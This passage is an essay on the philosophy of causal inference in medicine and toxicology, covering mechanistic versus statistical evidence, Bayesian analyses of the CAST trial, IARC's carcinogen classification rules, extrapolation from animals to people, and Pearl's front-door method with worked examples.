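CAST is therefore a strong objection to accepting a causal claim on mechanistic evidence alone. The objection doesn't apply to the Russo–Williamson thesis, which also requires a correlation between the drug and survival, and nobody had established one.

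After the trial, mechanistic evidence became useful again for deciding which patients the result applied to. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors extended the result to other heart conditions without direct evidence. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* (2025) notes that in CAST the drugs multiplied the risk of death by 8.7 in patients whose heart attack had left no Q wave (a mark on the electrocardiogram that often goes with a larger scar), but by only 1.7 in patients with one. This suggests that the drugs are dangerous in combination with a poor blood supply, not with scar tissue, though a comparison of subgroups can't confirm that mechanism.

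### How Bayes' theorem combines the two

Stegenga analyses both cases with Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after some evidence E has come in:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before considering the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. In Stegenga's analysis, E is the new statistical evidence, such as a trial result, and knowledge of mechanisms helps set the prior.

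The theorem is easier to use with odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

Suppose a trial gives a positive result 80 per cent of the time if the treatment works (80 per cent power) and 5 per cent of the time if it does not. A positive result then multiplies the odds that the treatment works by 0.80 / 0.05, which is 16. If the prior probability was 0.5, the odds rise from 1:1 to 16:1 and the probability becomes 16/17, or about 0.94. If the prior probability was one in a million, it becomes only about 16 in a million.

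Bias makes a positive result less informative. Suppose there is also a 20 per cent chance that a flaw in the trial would produce a positive result whether or not the treatment works. The probability of a positive result rises from 0.80 to 0.84 if the treatment works, but from 0.05 to 0.24 if it does not. The result now multiplies the odds by only 3.5.

| Prior | After a positive result, no bias | After a positive result, 20% chance of bias |
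|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 1 in a million | 16 in a million | 3.5 in a million |

Even many positive trials would not make retroactive prayer believable if a flaw shared by all of them were much more probable to begin with. Five independent and unbiased positive trials would multiply the odds by 16⁵, or about a million, and raise the probability to roughly one half. But suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a flaw common to all the trials guarantees a positive result. That flaw starts out ten thousand times more probable than the prayer effect and makes every positive result at least as likely, so it stays at least ten thousand times more probable however many trials succeed.

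The same arithmetic explains why CAST changed people's minds. The deaths it recorded are over a thousand times more probable if the drugs roughly double the death rate than if they have no effect. Someone who started out 99 per cent sure that the drugs had no effect, with a 1 per cent chance that they doubled the death rate, should have ended up more than 90 per cent sure that they doubled it. Doctors' confidence in the mechanism justified a high prior for a benefit, but not one nearly high enough to outweigh these data.

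### Four arguments and when they hold

Stegenga uses the theorem to assess two arguments for relying on statistics alone and two for bringing in mechanisms.

His "evidence-based argument" is that if the best population studies show that a treatment works, we need nothing more. James Lind, for example, found in the eighteenth century that citrus fruit relieved scurvy, when nobody knew about vitamins. In Stegenga's analysis, the argument holds when the likelihood is extreme and the prior is not. More precisely, the ratio of the likelihood to the false-positive rate has to be extreme. A likelihood of 0.99 gives little support if a biased study would have produced the same result 90 per cent of the time even if the treatment didn't work, while 0.80 gives a lot if the false-positive rate is 5 per cent. Stegenga takes account of this later, when he discusses bias. He adds that we must know something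 about mechanisms to judge that the prior is not extreme, so the argument doesn't remove the need for them.

The "trouble-in-the-box argument" is that mechanistic reasoning misleads us too often to be worth using. Doctors once bled psychotic patients because they thought the illness came from too much blood and yellow bile. CAST is the usual modern example. The body is full of feedback, and intervening on one part can change how other parts behave. The argument holds when we know too little about the mechanism to shift the prior far in either direction. Howick would trust mechanistic reasoning only when our knowledge of the mechanism is "not incomplete". Stegenga replies that this knowledge is nearly always incomplete in medicine and social science, so Howick's standard, taken literally, would rule out almost all such reasoning.

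On the other side, the "know-how argument" is that someone who knows how a cause produces an effect already knows that it does. We know how parachutes work, for example, so we don't need a randomised trial to know that they do. Conversely, we know enough to be sure that the prayer in the prayer trial had no effect. The argument holds when background knowledge justifies a prior very close to 0 or 1. Stegenga concedes that this is uncommon in research, because scientists seldom test what they are already sure about. The argument works better for vague predictions. If a drug alters the activity of many genes throughout the body, we can be fairly confident that it will have many side effects, even if we can't say which.

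The "trouble-in-the-data argument" is that trials are often biased, so statistical evidence needs support from evidence with different weaknesses. Stegenga represents bias through P(E), the probability of getting the evidence whether or not the treatment works. The more ways a study could have produced a positive result without the treatment working, the higher P(E) is, and the less the result confirms that the treatment works. The argument holds when the method is unreliable and the result is not striking enough to make up for it. In the last column of the table, a positive trial multiplies the odds by only 3.5, so the final probability depends much more on the prior.

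### Whether the prior makes mechanisms necessary

Stegenga concludes that Bayesian reasoning vindicates the requirement to use both statistical and mechanistic evidence. Bayes' theorem needs a prior, but it does not restrict where the prior comes from. Stegenga himself mentions past statistical evidence as another source, and calls putting mechanisms in the prior merely "a convenient representation".

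Suppose researchers know nothing about how a new drug works, but know that one in ten drugs at this stage of testing is effective. They can start with a probability of 0.1 that the drug works. Two independent and unbiased positive trials multiply the odds by 256, which raises the probability to about 0.97. The researchers can then be confident that the drug works without any mechanistic evidence about this drug.

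The theorem does show that ignoring relevant mechanistic evidence is a mistake. If researchers learn that the drug never reaches the organ it is meant to treat, they can't reasonably keep the prior at 0.1. This is a good argument against the view that we need not consider mechanistic evidence at all. It supports Evidential Pluralism's rule about which studies to assess, but not its requirement to establish a mechanism.

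Stegenga's point that we need mechanistic knowledge to judge whether a prior is extreme doesn't close this gap, because it is often enough to notice that nothing we know makes the effect nearly impossible. This requires much less than evidence of a mechanism, and defenders of purely statistical inference could easily accept it. Stegenga also takes mechanistic evidence to mean specific information about the causal chain, so he rejects Williamson's reply that excellent statistics can themselves show that a mechanism exists. This definition makes the requirement for mechanistic evidence more substantial but harder to defend, because the early researchers on smoking had little such information.

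### Separate reports on one hypothesis

One can also treat mechanistic evidence as evidence alongside the trials instead of putting it in the prior. Jürgen Landes, Barbara Osimani and Roland Poellinger proposed a way to do this in *Epistemology of causal inference in pharmacology* (2018). Landes, Osimani and Francesco De Pretis later developed it into E-Synthesis, a framework for judging whether a drug causes a particular harm. Researchers need some way to combine evidence about harms because it often comes from a mix of case reports, observational studies and laboratory work.

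The framework uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows stand for probabilistic dependence. The top node is the hypothesis that the drug causes the harm. Arrows run from it to things we should expect if it is true, such as a correlation between drug and harm, more harm at higher doses, and a mechanism linking the drug to the harm. Arrows run from each of these to reports, the results of particular studies. How much a report counts also depends on the study's reliability and its relevance to the patients in question.

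A simplified example with invented numbers shows what this adds. Suppose the initial probability that a drug causes a harm is 20 per cent. If it does, there is both a correlation and a biological route from drug to harm. If it does not, there is still a 10 per cent chance of a correlation, due to a confounder, and separately a 30 per cent chance of a biological route whose effect something else cancels. An observational study reports a correlation 80 per cent of the time when there is one and 5 per cent of the time when there is none. A laboratory study reports a route 70 per cent of the time when there is one and 20 per cent of the time when there is none.

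If the drug is harmless, the observational study is positive with probability 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.125. A positive result therefore multiplies the odds of harm by 0.80 / 0.125, or 6.4. A positive result in the laboratory study multiplies them by 0.70 / 0.35, or 2.

| Evidence | Probability that the drug causes the harm |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| One positive laboratory study | 33% |
| One positive observational study | 62% |
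| Any number of positive observational studies | at most 71% |
| One positive study of each kind | 76% |

Repeating the observational study can make us certain of the correlation, but not that the drug is responsible for it, because every repetition may be affected by the same confounder. One fairly weak laboratory study adds more evidence that the drug is responsible than any number of repetitions. But laboratory studies alone could never raise the probability that the drug causes harm above 45 per cent, since a drug can have a mechanism for harm without causing harm on balance. Similarly, in the CAST trial, the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats but did not reduce deaths.

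In this example, it makes no difference whether the laboratory result goes into the prior or counts as a separate report. Doubling the odds and then multiplying them by 6.4 gives the same 76 per cent. The network is more useful when the reports are not independent, for instance when one company paid for several of them. Researchers can then link those reports to a single judgement of reliability, so that three studies with the same flaw do not count as three independent pieces of evidence.

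### Does mechanistic evidence invite motivated reasoning?

Giving weight to mechanisms also gives people more room to reach the conclusion they want. Jones, Trofimov, Wilde and Williamson (2026) answer this worry in *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?*, where they discuss several critics. Miriam Solomon warns that a story about a mechanism easily seems complete when it is not. Mattia Andreoletti and David Teira argue that a simple rule, such as approving a drug after two positive trials, is harder to manipulate than a standard that calls for judgement. Howick thinks that emphasising mechanisms "plays into the hands of industry", because it would have helped companies win approval for the heart drugs on the ground that they suppressed extra beats. Sung and Holman give the more recent example of aducanumab, which American regulators approved largely on mechanistic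 evidence and which was later withdrawn from use.

Jones and colleagues reply that it is a category error to rank mechanistic studies as low in quality. Such studies may be randomised trials, surveys, animal experiments or computer models, and researchers can check each for bias with a tool suited to its design. Because these designs have different weaknesses, agreement between them is harder to dismiss. Reviewers who must consider all the relevant studies also have less opportunity to pick the ones they like. Under Evidential Pluralism, the standard for calling a claim established is also higher than usual.

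The point about quality is correct, but it does not answer Howick's example. The evidence that the heart drugs suppressed extra beats was good and would have passed a check for bias, but people drew the wrong inference from it. Evidential Pluralism has a better answer because it also requires a correlation between the drug and survival. Applied as written, it would not have supported approval. The philosopher Bennett Holman doubts that such methods will be applied as written, and complains that the approach ignores the drug industry's influence. But he doesn't draw Howick's lesson from the heart drugs. According to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, he regards the episode as a case of massive bias by commercial sponsors, which gives no sufficient reason to prefer statistical to mechanistic evidence.

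Jones and colleagues offer Trofimov and Williamson's review of face-mask mandates during the Covid-19 pandemic as a demonstration. Trofimov and Williamson asked whether mandates reduced infections, and split the mechanism into two steps: mandates make people wear masks, and masks reduce transmission. On the first step, one study in the United States linked local mandates to a threefold increase in mask wearing. On the second, a Cochrane review of 18 trials had found little or no benefit, but Trofimov and Williamson judged it inconclusive because the trials were flawed. They concluded that mandates were effective.

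They may well be right about masks, but the review does little to ease the critics' worry. It discounted the unfavourable trials because of their flaws, but relied on a favourable review that drew mostly on observational studies at critical risk of bias. Trofimov and Williamson also used the mechanistic studies to raise their confidence in the correlation, then used the strength of the correlation to conclude that some mechanism was established, though they considered the proposed mechanism only "provisionally established". This can count the same evidence twice, which a Bayesian network would prevent by entering each report once. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the review was a trial run, without a systematic search or formal tools for assessing bias.

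Conventional reviewers also make debatable judgements, such as excluding everything except randomised trials. To find out which approach is more vulnerable to wishful thinking, someone would have to apply both to a large set of past questions and compare the conclusions with what later research showed. Jones and colleagues say that a comparison across a range of cases still has to be done.

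## Classifying carcinogens, where an agency has written rules for mechanistic evidence

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, judges whether chemicals, radiation and other exposures cause cancer in people. Nobody can ethically assign people at random to a suspected carcinogen, so IARC's experts rely on observational studies of people, experiments on animals, and studies of what the agent does inside the body. IARC's written rules for combining the three specify when mechanistic evidence changes a classification. Russo and Williamson cited IARC's practice in support of their thesis. The rules give mechanisms a large role, but they allow a causal conclusion without evidence of a mechanism, or without an established correlation in people.

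### How the rules work

IARC (2019) sets out its current rules in a document called the Preamble. A group of experts first grades each kind of evidence separately. Evidence from people is "sufficient" when studies show a positive association and the experts can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. It is "limited" when a causal interpretation is credible but they can't rule these out, and "inadequate" when the studies are too few, too poor or too inconsistent to support a conclusion. Evidence from animals is normally sufficient when the agent causes tumours in two species, in two independent studies of one species, or in both sexes of one species in a single well-run study.

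Mechanistic evidence is "strong" when results from several experimental systems agree. Most of it concerns ten "key characteristics", properties that known human carcinogens often have. A carcinogen may react readily with molecules such as DNA, damage genes, disrupt DNA repair, or change which genes are active without altering their sequence (an epigenetic change). It may cause chronic inflammation or oxidative stress (a build-up of reactive molecules that harm cells). It may suppress the immune system or act on receptors, as hormones do. It may also make cells immortal, or alter how they grow, die or get nutrients.

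IARC distinguishes these properties from mechanistic pathways, the sequences of events that lead to a tumour. The mechanistic evidence on an agent can therefore be strong in IARC's sense even when nobody knows how the agent would cause cancer.

The experts then combine the grades to place the agent in a group. Group 1 means the agent is carcinogenic to humans, 2A that it probably is, and 2B that it possibly is. The groups reflect the strength of the evidence, not the size of the risk.

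| Cancer in people | Cancer in animals | Key characteristics | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Not necessary | Not necessary | 1 |
| Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in exposed people | 1 |
| Limited | Sufficient | Anything weaker | 2A |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in human cells or tissues | 2A |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong, from any source | 2A |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Limited or inadequate | 2B |
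| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong in other experimental systems, or weaker | 2B |
| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong, from any source | 2B |

Mechanistic evidence can also raise or lower an agent's classification. If it shows that an agent belongs to a class with members already in Group 1 or 2A, the agent generally goes into 2A, even if nobody has tested it on animals. If it shows that the tumours in animals arise by a mechanism that does not operate in people, an agent that would otherwise be in 2A drops to 2B, and one that would be in 2B drops to Group 3, "not classifiable".

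### Mobile phones

In 2011 IARC put radiofrequency fields, including those from mobile phones, in Group 2B. It based this on limited evidence in people for glioma, a brain tumour, and acoustic neuroma, a tumour on the nerve for hearing and balance, according to its advisers' report on priorities (IARC 2024). Williamson uses the decision to illustrate the Russo–Williamson thesis. The largest study, INTERPHONE, found a correlation between the heaviest phone use and certain cancers, and a large Swedish study confirmed it. But the evidence for a mechanism was weak, and Williamson writes that this led the experts to consider chance or bias the most likely explanation.

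This supports the thesis less than it seems to. The experts graded the human evidence as limited, which means they judged that chance, bias or confounding might explain the correlation. An epidemiologist who ignored mechanisms could have declined to infer causation for the same reason. A better test would be a case where the correlation passed all the usual statistical checks and the experts still declined to call it causal because they knew of no mechanism.

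Later evidence has made the correlation itself more doubtful. *Decades of fear debunked?* (Humtsoe, 2026) reports on an overview of 13 reviews that the World Health Organization commissioned. The overview found no overall rise in cancers of the brain, head or neck among phone users. The evidence on brain cancer included 63 observational studies published between 1994 and 2022, according to *Study Finds No Link Between Cell Phones and Brain Cancer Risk* (MATR, 2026). Brain cancer did not become clearly more common as phones spread worldwide.

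The animal evidence has changed too. In 2018 the US National Toxicology Program linked radiofrequency exposure to rare tumours in rats, at doses of up to 6 watts per kilogram of body weight. Flash's *Οριστικά «αθώα» τα κινητά* reports that Korean and Japanese researchers then exposed the same kind of rat for 104 weeks. They found no significant increase in tumours and no genetic damage, but they used 4 watts per kilogram, according to To Vima's *Αθώα τα κινητά, δεν προκαλούν καρκίνο* (2026). Their result therefore limits what the American study implies for phone users but doesn't refute it.

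Humtsoe also makes the common mechanistic argument that radiation from phones has too little energy to damage DNA. This makes it less likely that phones cause cancer, but it rules out only one way they could. Several of the key characteristics, such as immune suppression and chronic inflammation, don't require direct damage to DNA.

It will be hard to move phones from "possibly carcinogenic" to a verdict of no effect. Under IARC's rules, latency periods much shorter than about 30 years cannot provide evidence that an agent doesn't cause cancer, and few people had mobile phones before the mid-1990s. IARC's advisers have recommended a new evaluation, but not before late 2027, according to Microwave News, a newsletter on non-ionising radiation. IFLScience's *As RFK Jr. Opens Inquiry On Disputed Health Effects Of Cellphone Radiation* (2026) reports that the US government has opened its own inquiry.

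### Aristolochic acid and PFOA

IARC classified aristolochic acid, a poison in some plants that people have used as herbal remedies, as probably carcinogenic in 2002 and moved it to Group 1 in 2009 because of mechanistic evidence. The human evidence about the acid itself was still limited, because people had taken it in whole plants along with everything else the plants contain. But the acid binds to DNA and tends to cause a particular mutation that is otherwise uncommon, and researchers had found both the bound acid and the mutation in patients with tumours of the urinary tract. Some other habit of people who take herbal remedies might explain a raised cancer rate, but it would be unlikely to cause the same changes in their DNA.

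The findings about PFOA, a long-lasting chemical used in stain- and water-resistant coatings, were less specific. IARC's experts moved it from Group 2B to Group 1 in November 2023, for reasons given in *Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) and Perfluorooctanesulfonic Acid (PFOS)* (2025). The human evidence was limited. Some studies found more kidney cancer among people with higher exposure, but the main analyses of two others did not, and the evidence on testicular cancer was thin. The animal evidence was sufficient because one study found increases in tumours in both male and female rats.

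These two grades alone would have put PFOA in Group 2A, but strong mechanistic evidence in exposed people raised it to Group 1. *Carcinogenicity of perfluorooctanoic acid and perfluorooctanesulfonic acid* (Zahm, Bonde and colleagues, 2023) describes two main findings. Mothers with more PFOA in their blood had children with different patterns of DNA methylation, chemical tags that help control which genes are active. One study found that some of these differences lasted from birth into adolescence. People with more exposure also had more infections and responded less well to vaccines.

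Both findings are associations from studies of people, so confounders can also affect them. They concern steps that might lead to cancer, but nobody has traced those steps to a kidney or testicular tumour. The findings still have some value, because a confounder that explained the link with kidney cancer wouldn't necessarily explain poor responses to vaccines. But they cannot show that PFOA caused particular tumours, whereas the mutations from aristolochic acid help to show which tumours it caused.

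When mechanistic evidence is strong, a chemical's classification can depend heavily on a single animal experiment. IARC's experts found that the related chemical PFOS causes the same two kinds of change in exposed people. They put it in Group 2B because the evidence from human cancer studies was inadequate and the main rat study found a sufficient increase in tumours only in females. If the males had shown a similar increase, the animal evidence could have counted as sufficient and PFOS would have qualified for Group 1.

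Strong mechanistic evidence did not change IARC's 2024 classification of talc. IARC (2024) lists limited evidence of ovarian cancer in people, sufficient evidence in animals, and strong mechanistic evidence in human cells and experimental systems. The first two grades were already enough to put talc in Group 2A. The same mechanistic findings in exposed people would have put it in Group 1.

*Understanding IARC's PFOA and PFOS carcinogenicity assessments* (2024) argues that the experts overstated the evidence, because the associations in people were weak and inconsistent. The American Chemistry Council, which lobbies for chemical manufacturers, objects more generally to upgrading agents because of their activity in tests for key characteristics. It has an interest in the outcome, but the problem it raises is real. Researchers drew up the list of characteristics by looking at known carcinogens.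 To judge how strongly a characteristic indicates that a substance causes cancer, we also need to know how common it is among substances that don't. If 90 per cent of carcinogens cause oxidative stress but so do 60 per cent of other chemicals, finding it multiplies the odds of carcinogenicity by only 1.5. IARC does warn that oxidative stress is weak evidence by itself, but the council argues that the warning should cover other characteristics too.

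### Where the rules depart from the thesis

The first row of the table departs most clearly from the view that a causal claim needs mechanistic evidence. When the human evidence is sufficient, IARC counts the causal claim as established and says that mechanistic evidence is "not necessary". In 2024, for example, it put acrylonitrile, a chemical used to make plastics and synthetic fibres, in Group 1 on sufficient evidence of lung cancer in people. Williamson had earlier used acrylonitrile as an example of a downgrade, because IARC considered it a likely human carcinogen in 1987 but lowered its classification in 1999, when further studies suggested that smoking explained its correlation with cancer.

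The philosophers Bert Leuridan and Erik Weber called for reform of rules of this kind because they thought IARC gave mechanistic knowledge too small a role in ruling out confounders and in extrapolating from animals to people. Williamson's answer to the smoking case suggests a milder response, that if the experts really have excluded every non-causal explanation, they have also shown that some mechanism exists. Mechanisms also count informally under the Preamble, because the experts gain confidence in human studies that agree with biological knowledge. In the acrylonitrile decision they also had strong mechanistic evidence from experimental systems, so it is hard to say whether the human studies alone would have convinced them. Still, the written rule requires only good human studies, which is much closer to Broadbent's view than to the thesis.

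The rule in the second row departs from the thesis in the other direction. It lets IARC put an agent in Group 1 when the human evidence is limited or even inadequate, so nobody has established a correlation between the agent and cancer in people. PFOA got into Group 1 this way, and so, in Williamson's account, did benzo[a]pyrene, the chemical from cigarette smoke. IARC found no studies that measured both people's exposure to benzo[a]pyrene and relevant cancers, but it had excellent animal studies and good evidence that the mechanism was similar in people.

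Defenders of the thesis can reply that the experts established the correlation indirectly. They knew that the chemical caused cancer in animals and that people's bodies would process it similarly, so they could infer that it also raises the cancer rate in people. Whether this reply succeeds depends on how reliable such an inference can be.

### From animals to people

Extrapolation means applying a causal claim to a population other than the one researchers studied. It can easily fail even when both populations are human. *What is mechanistic evidence, and why do we need it* (Marchionni and Reijula, 2018) discusses a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that successfully taught mothers to feed their children better. A similar programme failed in Bangladesh, partly because mothers-in-law there often decide what children eat. More trials in Tamil Nadu would not have revealed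 this problem, but planners who knew how the programme worked would have known what to check.

A chemical can cause tumours in animals through a mechanism that doesn't operate in people. Male rats given d-limonene, a compound in citrus peel, develop tumours through a protein that only male rats have, so IARC did not extend the finding to people. IARC changed its rating of another chemical, DEHP, twice. Williamson recounts that researchers had established by 1982 that DEHP, which makes plastics flexible, caused cancer in animals. In 2000 IARC lowered DEHP's rating because the liver tumours in rats and mice seemed to arise by a mechanism that didn't matter in people. In 2011 it raised the rating again after new studies pointed to other pathways, some of which do matter in people. Both changes depended on evidence about mechanisms, so a system that ranks clinical studies by their design could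 not explain them.

The philosopher Daniel Steel described a problem he called the extrapolator's circle. To extrapolate from rats to people, we need to know that the two are similar in the respects that matter causally. But it seems we could know this only if we already knew whether the chemical causes cancer in people, and then we would not need the rat studies.

Steel proposes comparing the mechanism in the two species at selected stages. Researchers first learn how the chemical causes cancer in rats: which enzymes break it down, what they turn it into, and how the product alters DNA. They then check the stages where humans are most likely to differ, for instance by testing in human cells whether the enzymes produce the same harmful product. They can do this without data on human cancer rates, and they can choose the stages by learning from other chemicals where rats and people usually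 differ.

This breaks the circle for a single mechanism, but people might have a second mechanism that cancels the first. In the early twentieth century the Russian pathologist Nikolai Anitschkow showed that dietary cholesterol hardens the arteries of rabbits, and that the same mechanism exists in people. But rats and some other non-herbivores didn't show the effect, which suggested that something counteracts it in them. People might have had the same protection. As Williamson says, researchers therefore have to compare the whole structure of relevant mechanisms. This is much harder than comparing a few stages, and it brings back part of the circle, because the surest way to find out whether people have a counteracting mechanism is to measure the effect in them.

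Testing several species helps somewhat. If a chemical causes cancer in animals whose bodies differ in many ways, the effect probably doesn't depend on a peculiarity of one species, and people are less likely to be an exception. Researchers can argue this way without knowing the mechanism in detail. IARC's rule that tumours in two species count as sufficient evidence fits this reasoning well, but its rule that tumours in both sexes of one species can also be enough does not.

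PFOA is therefore a hard case for defenders of the thesis. The evidence of sufficient quality came from one species, which developed tumours in the liver, pancreas and uterus, while the suspected cancers in people are in the kidney and testis. PFOA also stays in the human body for years but leaves the bodies of laboratory animals within hours to months. Williamson's account of extrapolation requires researchers to establish that the mechanisms are similar, whereas IARC presumes that an agent which causes cancer in animals is a potential hazard to people unless there is strong evidence that the mechanism is peculiar to the animals. The shared signs of immune suppression and epigenetic change suggest some similarity between rats and people, but they fall well short of showing that PFOA causes tumours in both by the same route. IARC's presumption makes good sense for an agency that warns of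 hazards, but it is a weaker basis for claiming to have established that PFOA causes cancer in people.

### Grading mechanistic studies in medicine

Under its rules, IARC grades mechanistic studies by quality and lets the grade affect its conclusion, which the usual hierarchies of evidence-based medicine do not do. EBM+, which philosophers and health researchers developed from Evidential Pluralism, would bring medicine closer to IARC's practice. Reviewers would assess trials, but they would also ask what features a proposed mechanism should have and look for studies that tested for those features. Finding a feature supports the causal claim, and failing to find it counts against the claim.

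Marchionni and Reijula agree that policymakers need information about mechanisms, but deny that this is an argument against evidence hierarchies. Like Illari, they distinguish evidence about a mechanism from the method that produced it, which can be a randomised trial. Reviewers could then rank studies of each step between cause and effect by design, as evidence-based medicine ranks studies of the whole path. This is a fair point, but it doesn't defend the existing systems, most of which have reviewers grade studies of the final outcome and include no instructions for the steps in between.

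Greenhalgh, Helm and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol*, plan to test such an approach on face masks. An earlier Cochrane review of randomised trials found the evidence that masks work weak and inconclusive, while an earlier review led by Greenhalgh, which added mechanistic studies, found it strong. Like Trofimov and Williamson's review of mask mandates, the new project will treat the effect of masks separately from the effect of mandates on mask wearing. It will use laboratory studies of how particles spread and how well masks filter them to assess masks, and surveys, interviews and legal studies to assess mandates.

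The team will then combine these studies with trials and observational studies in a method they call "systematic review+". They intend to judge first whether masks work, and then to use a Bayesian network to calculate how confident one should be and how large the effect is. The network should also show which kind of further study would be most useful. They will compare the result with the Cochrane review, Greenhalgh's earlier review, and a theory-based review of some of the same material.

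Knowledge of mechanisms could help a great deal in interpreting the trials. Most measured only whether masks protected the wearer, not other people. Some tested advice to wear a mask, which many participants ignored. Such a trial may show no benefit even if masks block infection well. But filtration in a laboratory doesn't guarantee fewer infections, just as suppressing extra heartbeats didn't guarantee survival.

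The plan is more careful than the review by Trofimov and Williamson, who are both on the team. Two people will select the studies independently, and the team will use formal tools to check for bias. However, the team will start from the studies in Greenhalgh's earlier review and choose a varied sample of the most robust and influential ones, rather than include every eligible study. The team also says already that it expects mechanistic evidence to support stronger causal claims. If the new review favours masks, critics may reasonably ask how much of that result came from the choice of studies. IARC's experts have to make difficult judgements too, but their rules fix in advance what follows from a given set of grades.

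## Smoking, tar and cancer in a causal graph, where a mediator reveals the effect

Greenhalgh's team plans to study separate steps between mask mandates and infections, then work out what the steps jointly imply. With a causal graph, researchers can sometimes calculate this exactly. In Judea Pearl's standard example, an unmeasured gene, like the one Fisher had suggested, makes people both more inclined to smoke and more prone to lung cancer. Researchers then cannot tell from data on smoking and cancer alone how much smoking contributes to the disease. But if they also measure the tar in people's lungs, a mediator between smoking and cancer, they can calculate the effect, provided that some strong assumptions about the mechanism are true.

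### The front-door method

Pearl (1993), in *Mediating Instrumental Variables*, draws a graph with arrows from smoking to tar and from tar to cancer. An unmeasured genotype has arrows to smoking and cancer but not to tar, and no arrow runs directly from smoking to cancer.

Without tar, the graph would have an arrow from smoking to cancer and a confounder that affects both. In *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (1995), Pearl explains that nobody can calculate the effect in that case because any part of the correlation might come from the confounder. Two models could give the same observable frequencies but different predictions of what would happen if people stopped smoking.

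Measuring tar splits the problem into two easier ones. The danger in each is a back-door path, which starts with an arrow into the supposed cause and can make it correlate with the supposed effect even if neither affects the other.

The first problem is to find the effect of smoking on tar. The only back-door path runs from smoking through the genotype and cancer to tar. Cancer is a collider on this path, so the path is blocked unless we condition on cancer. The share of smokers who have tar therefore equals the share of people who would have tar if we made everyone smoke.

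The second problem is to estimate the effect of tar on cancer. A back-door path runs from tar through smoking and the genotype to cancer. Conditioning on smoking blocks this path, so researchers can compare cancer rates in people with and without tar, separately among smokers and non-smokers, and average the results.

Pearl calls this the front-door method. With x for smoking, z for tar and y for cancer, the formula is:

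P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(z | x) · [ Σ P(y | x′, z) · P(x′) ]

The outer sum runs over the values of z and the inner sum over the values of x′. P(z | x) is the probability of tar status z given smoking status x. The bracket is the probability of cancer if we set tar to z from outside. P(y | x′, z) is the cancer rate among people with smoking status x′ and tar status z, and P(x′) weights that rate by the share of the whole population with smoking status x′. The formula uses x′ as well as x because making someone smoke changes their tar but not their genes, so we average over all smokers and non-smokers to keep the mix of genotypes as it was.

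If all the effects are linear, the formula reduces to the effect of smoking on tar multiplied by the effect of tar on cancer among people with the same smoking habits.

### Pearl's invented data

Pearl made up the following figures to illustrate the formula. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Causal Inference*, a blog post on the example, reproduces them from his book *Causality*.

| | Share of population | Cancer rate |
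|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers without tar | 47.5% | 10% |
| Non-smokers with tar | 2.5% | 5% |
| Smokers without tar | 2.5% | 90% |
| Smokers with tar | 47.5% | 85% |

Half the population smokes, and 95 per cent of smokers have tar, against 5 per cent of non-smokers. Smoking looks very harmful, because the cancer rate is 85.25 per cent among smokers (0.95 × 85 + 0.05 × 90) and 9.75 per cent among non-smokers (0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 10).

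For the front-door calculation, we start with the effect of tar. Within each group, people with tar have a cancer rate 5 points lower than people without it. Since half the population smokes, setting tar from outside gives these rates:

- With tar: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 85 = 45 per cent
- Without tar: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 90 = 50 per cent

We then weight these by how likely each choice is to produce tar:

- If everyone smoked: 0.95 × 45 + 0.05 × 50 = 45.25 per cent
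- If nobody smoked: 0.05 × 45 + 0.95 × 50 = 49.75 per cent

The blog post rounds these to 45 and 50 per cent. Smoking now lowers the risk of cancer by 4.5 points, whereas in the raw comparison it raised the risk by 75.5. The 4.5 matches the product of the two steps, since smoking raises the chance of tar by 90 points, tar lowers the risk of cancer by 5 points, and 0.90 × 5 is 4.5.

Pearl chose the numbers to support the genotype theory, and says that real studies should show the opposite, with tar increasing the risk in both smokers and non-smokers. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, use the same table with "cancer" and "no cancer" swapped. In that version, 14.75 per cent of smokers have cancer, against 90.25 per cent of non-smokers, but the formula implies that smoking increases the risk. *front door criterion* (2025), a worked note on the textbook's example,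 gives the exact risks as 54.75 per cent with smoking and 50.25 per cent without it.

### What the data cannot test

The calculation depends on four assumptions:

- Smoking affects cancer only through tar.
- Nothing unmeasured affects both smoking and tar.
- Among people with the same smoking habits, nothing unmeasured affects both tar and cancer.
- Some smokers have no tar, and some non-smokers have it.

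Researchers can check the fourth by looking at the table. But the estimate depends heavily on the two unusual groups, which are small. In a study of 1,000 people, each would contain only 25, so the estimated effect of tar would be imprecise.

The data cannot test the other three. Suppose that 95 per cent of smokers and 5 per cent of non-smokers carry the gene. Among people without tar, the risk of cancer is 94.4 per cent for carriers and 5.6 per cent for non-carriers. Tar lowers everyone's risk by 5 points, and smoking affects the risk only by producing tar. These figures reproduce Pearl's table, and in this case smoking lowers the risk of cancer by 4.5 points.

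Now suppose there is no such gene. Smoking raises the risk of cancer by 80 points through some route other than tar, and tar still lowers it by 5. These assumptions produce the same table, but here smoking raises the risk by 75.5 points overall, so the raw comparison is correct. A larger sample would not help us tell the two stories apart, because both imply the same observable frequencies for these three variables.

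By Cornfield's reasoning, the gene would have to be extraordinarily powerful, and in the first story carriers have about 17 times the risk of other people. A researcher might reasonably find a second route from smoke to cancer much more believable than such a gene, but that judgement would rest on background knowledge, not on the data in the table.

The assumptions are doubtful even for real smoking data. *The Paper of How* (Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler, 2024) reports the objections that smoking may cause cancer by routes other than tar, and that a hazardous workplace may cause both tar deposits and cancer. Pearl himself says in a lecture that the derivation does not settle the debate over smoking, because both sides might reject its assumptions.

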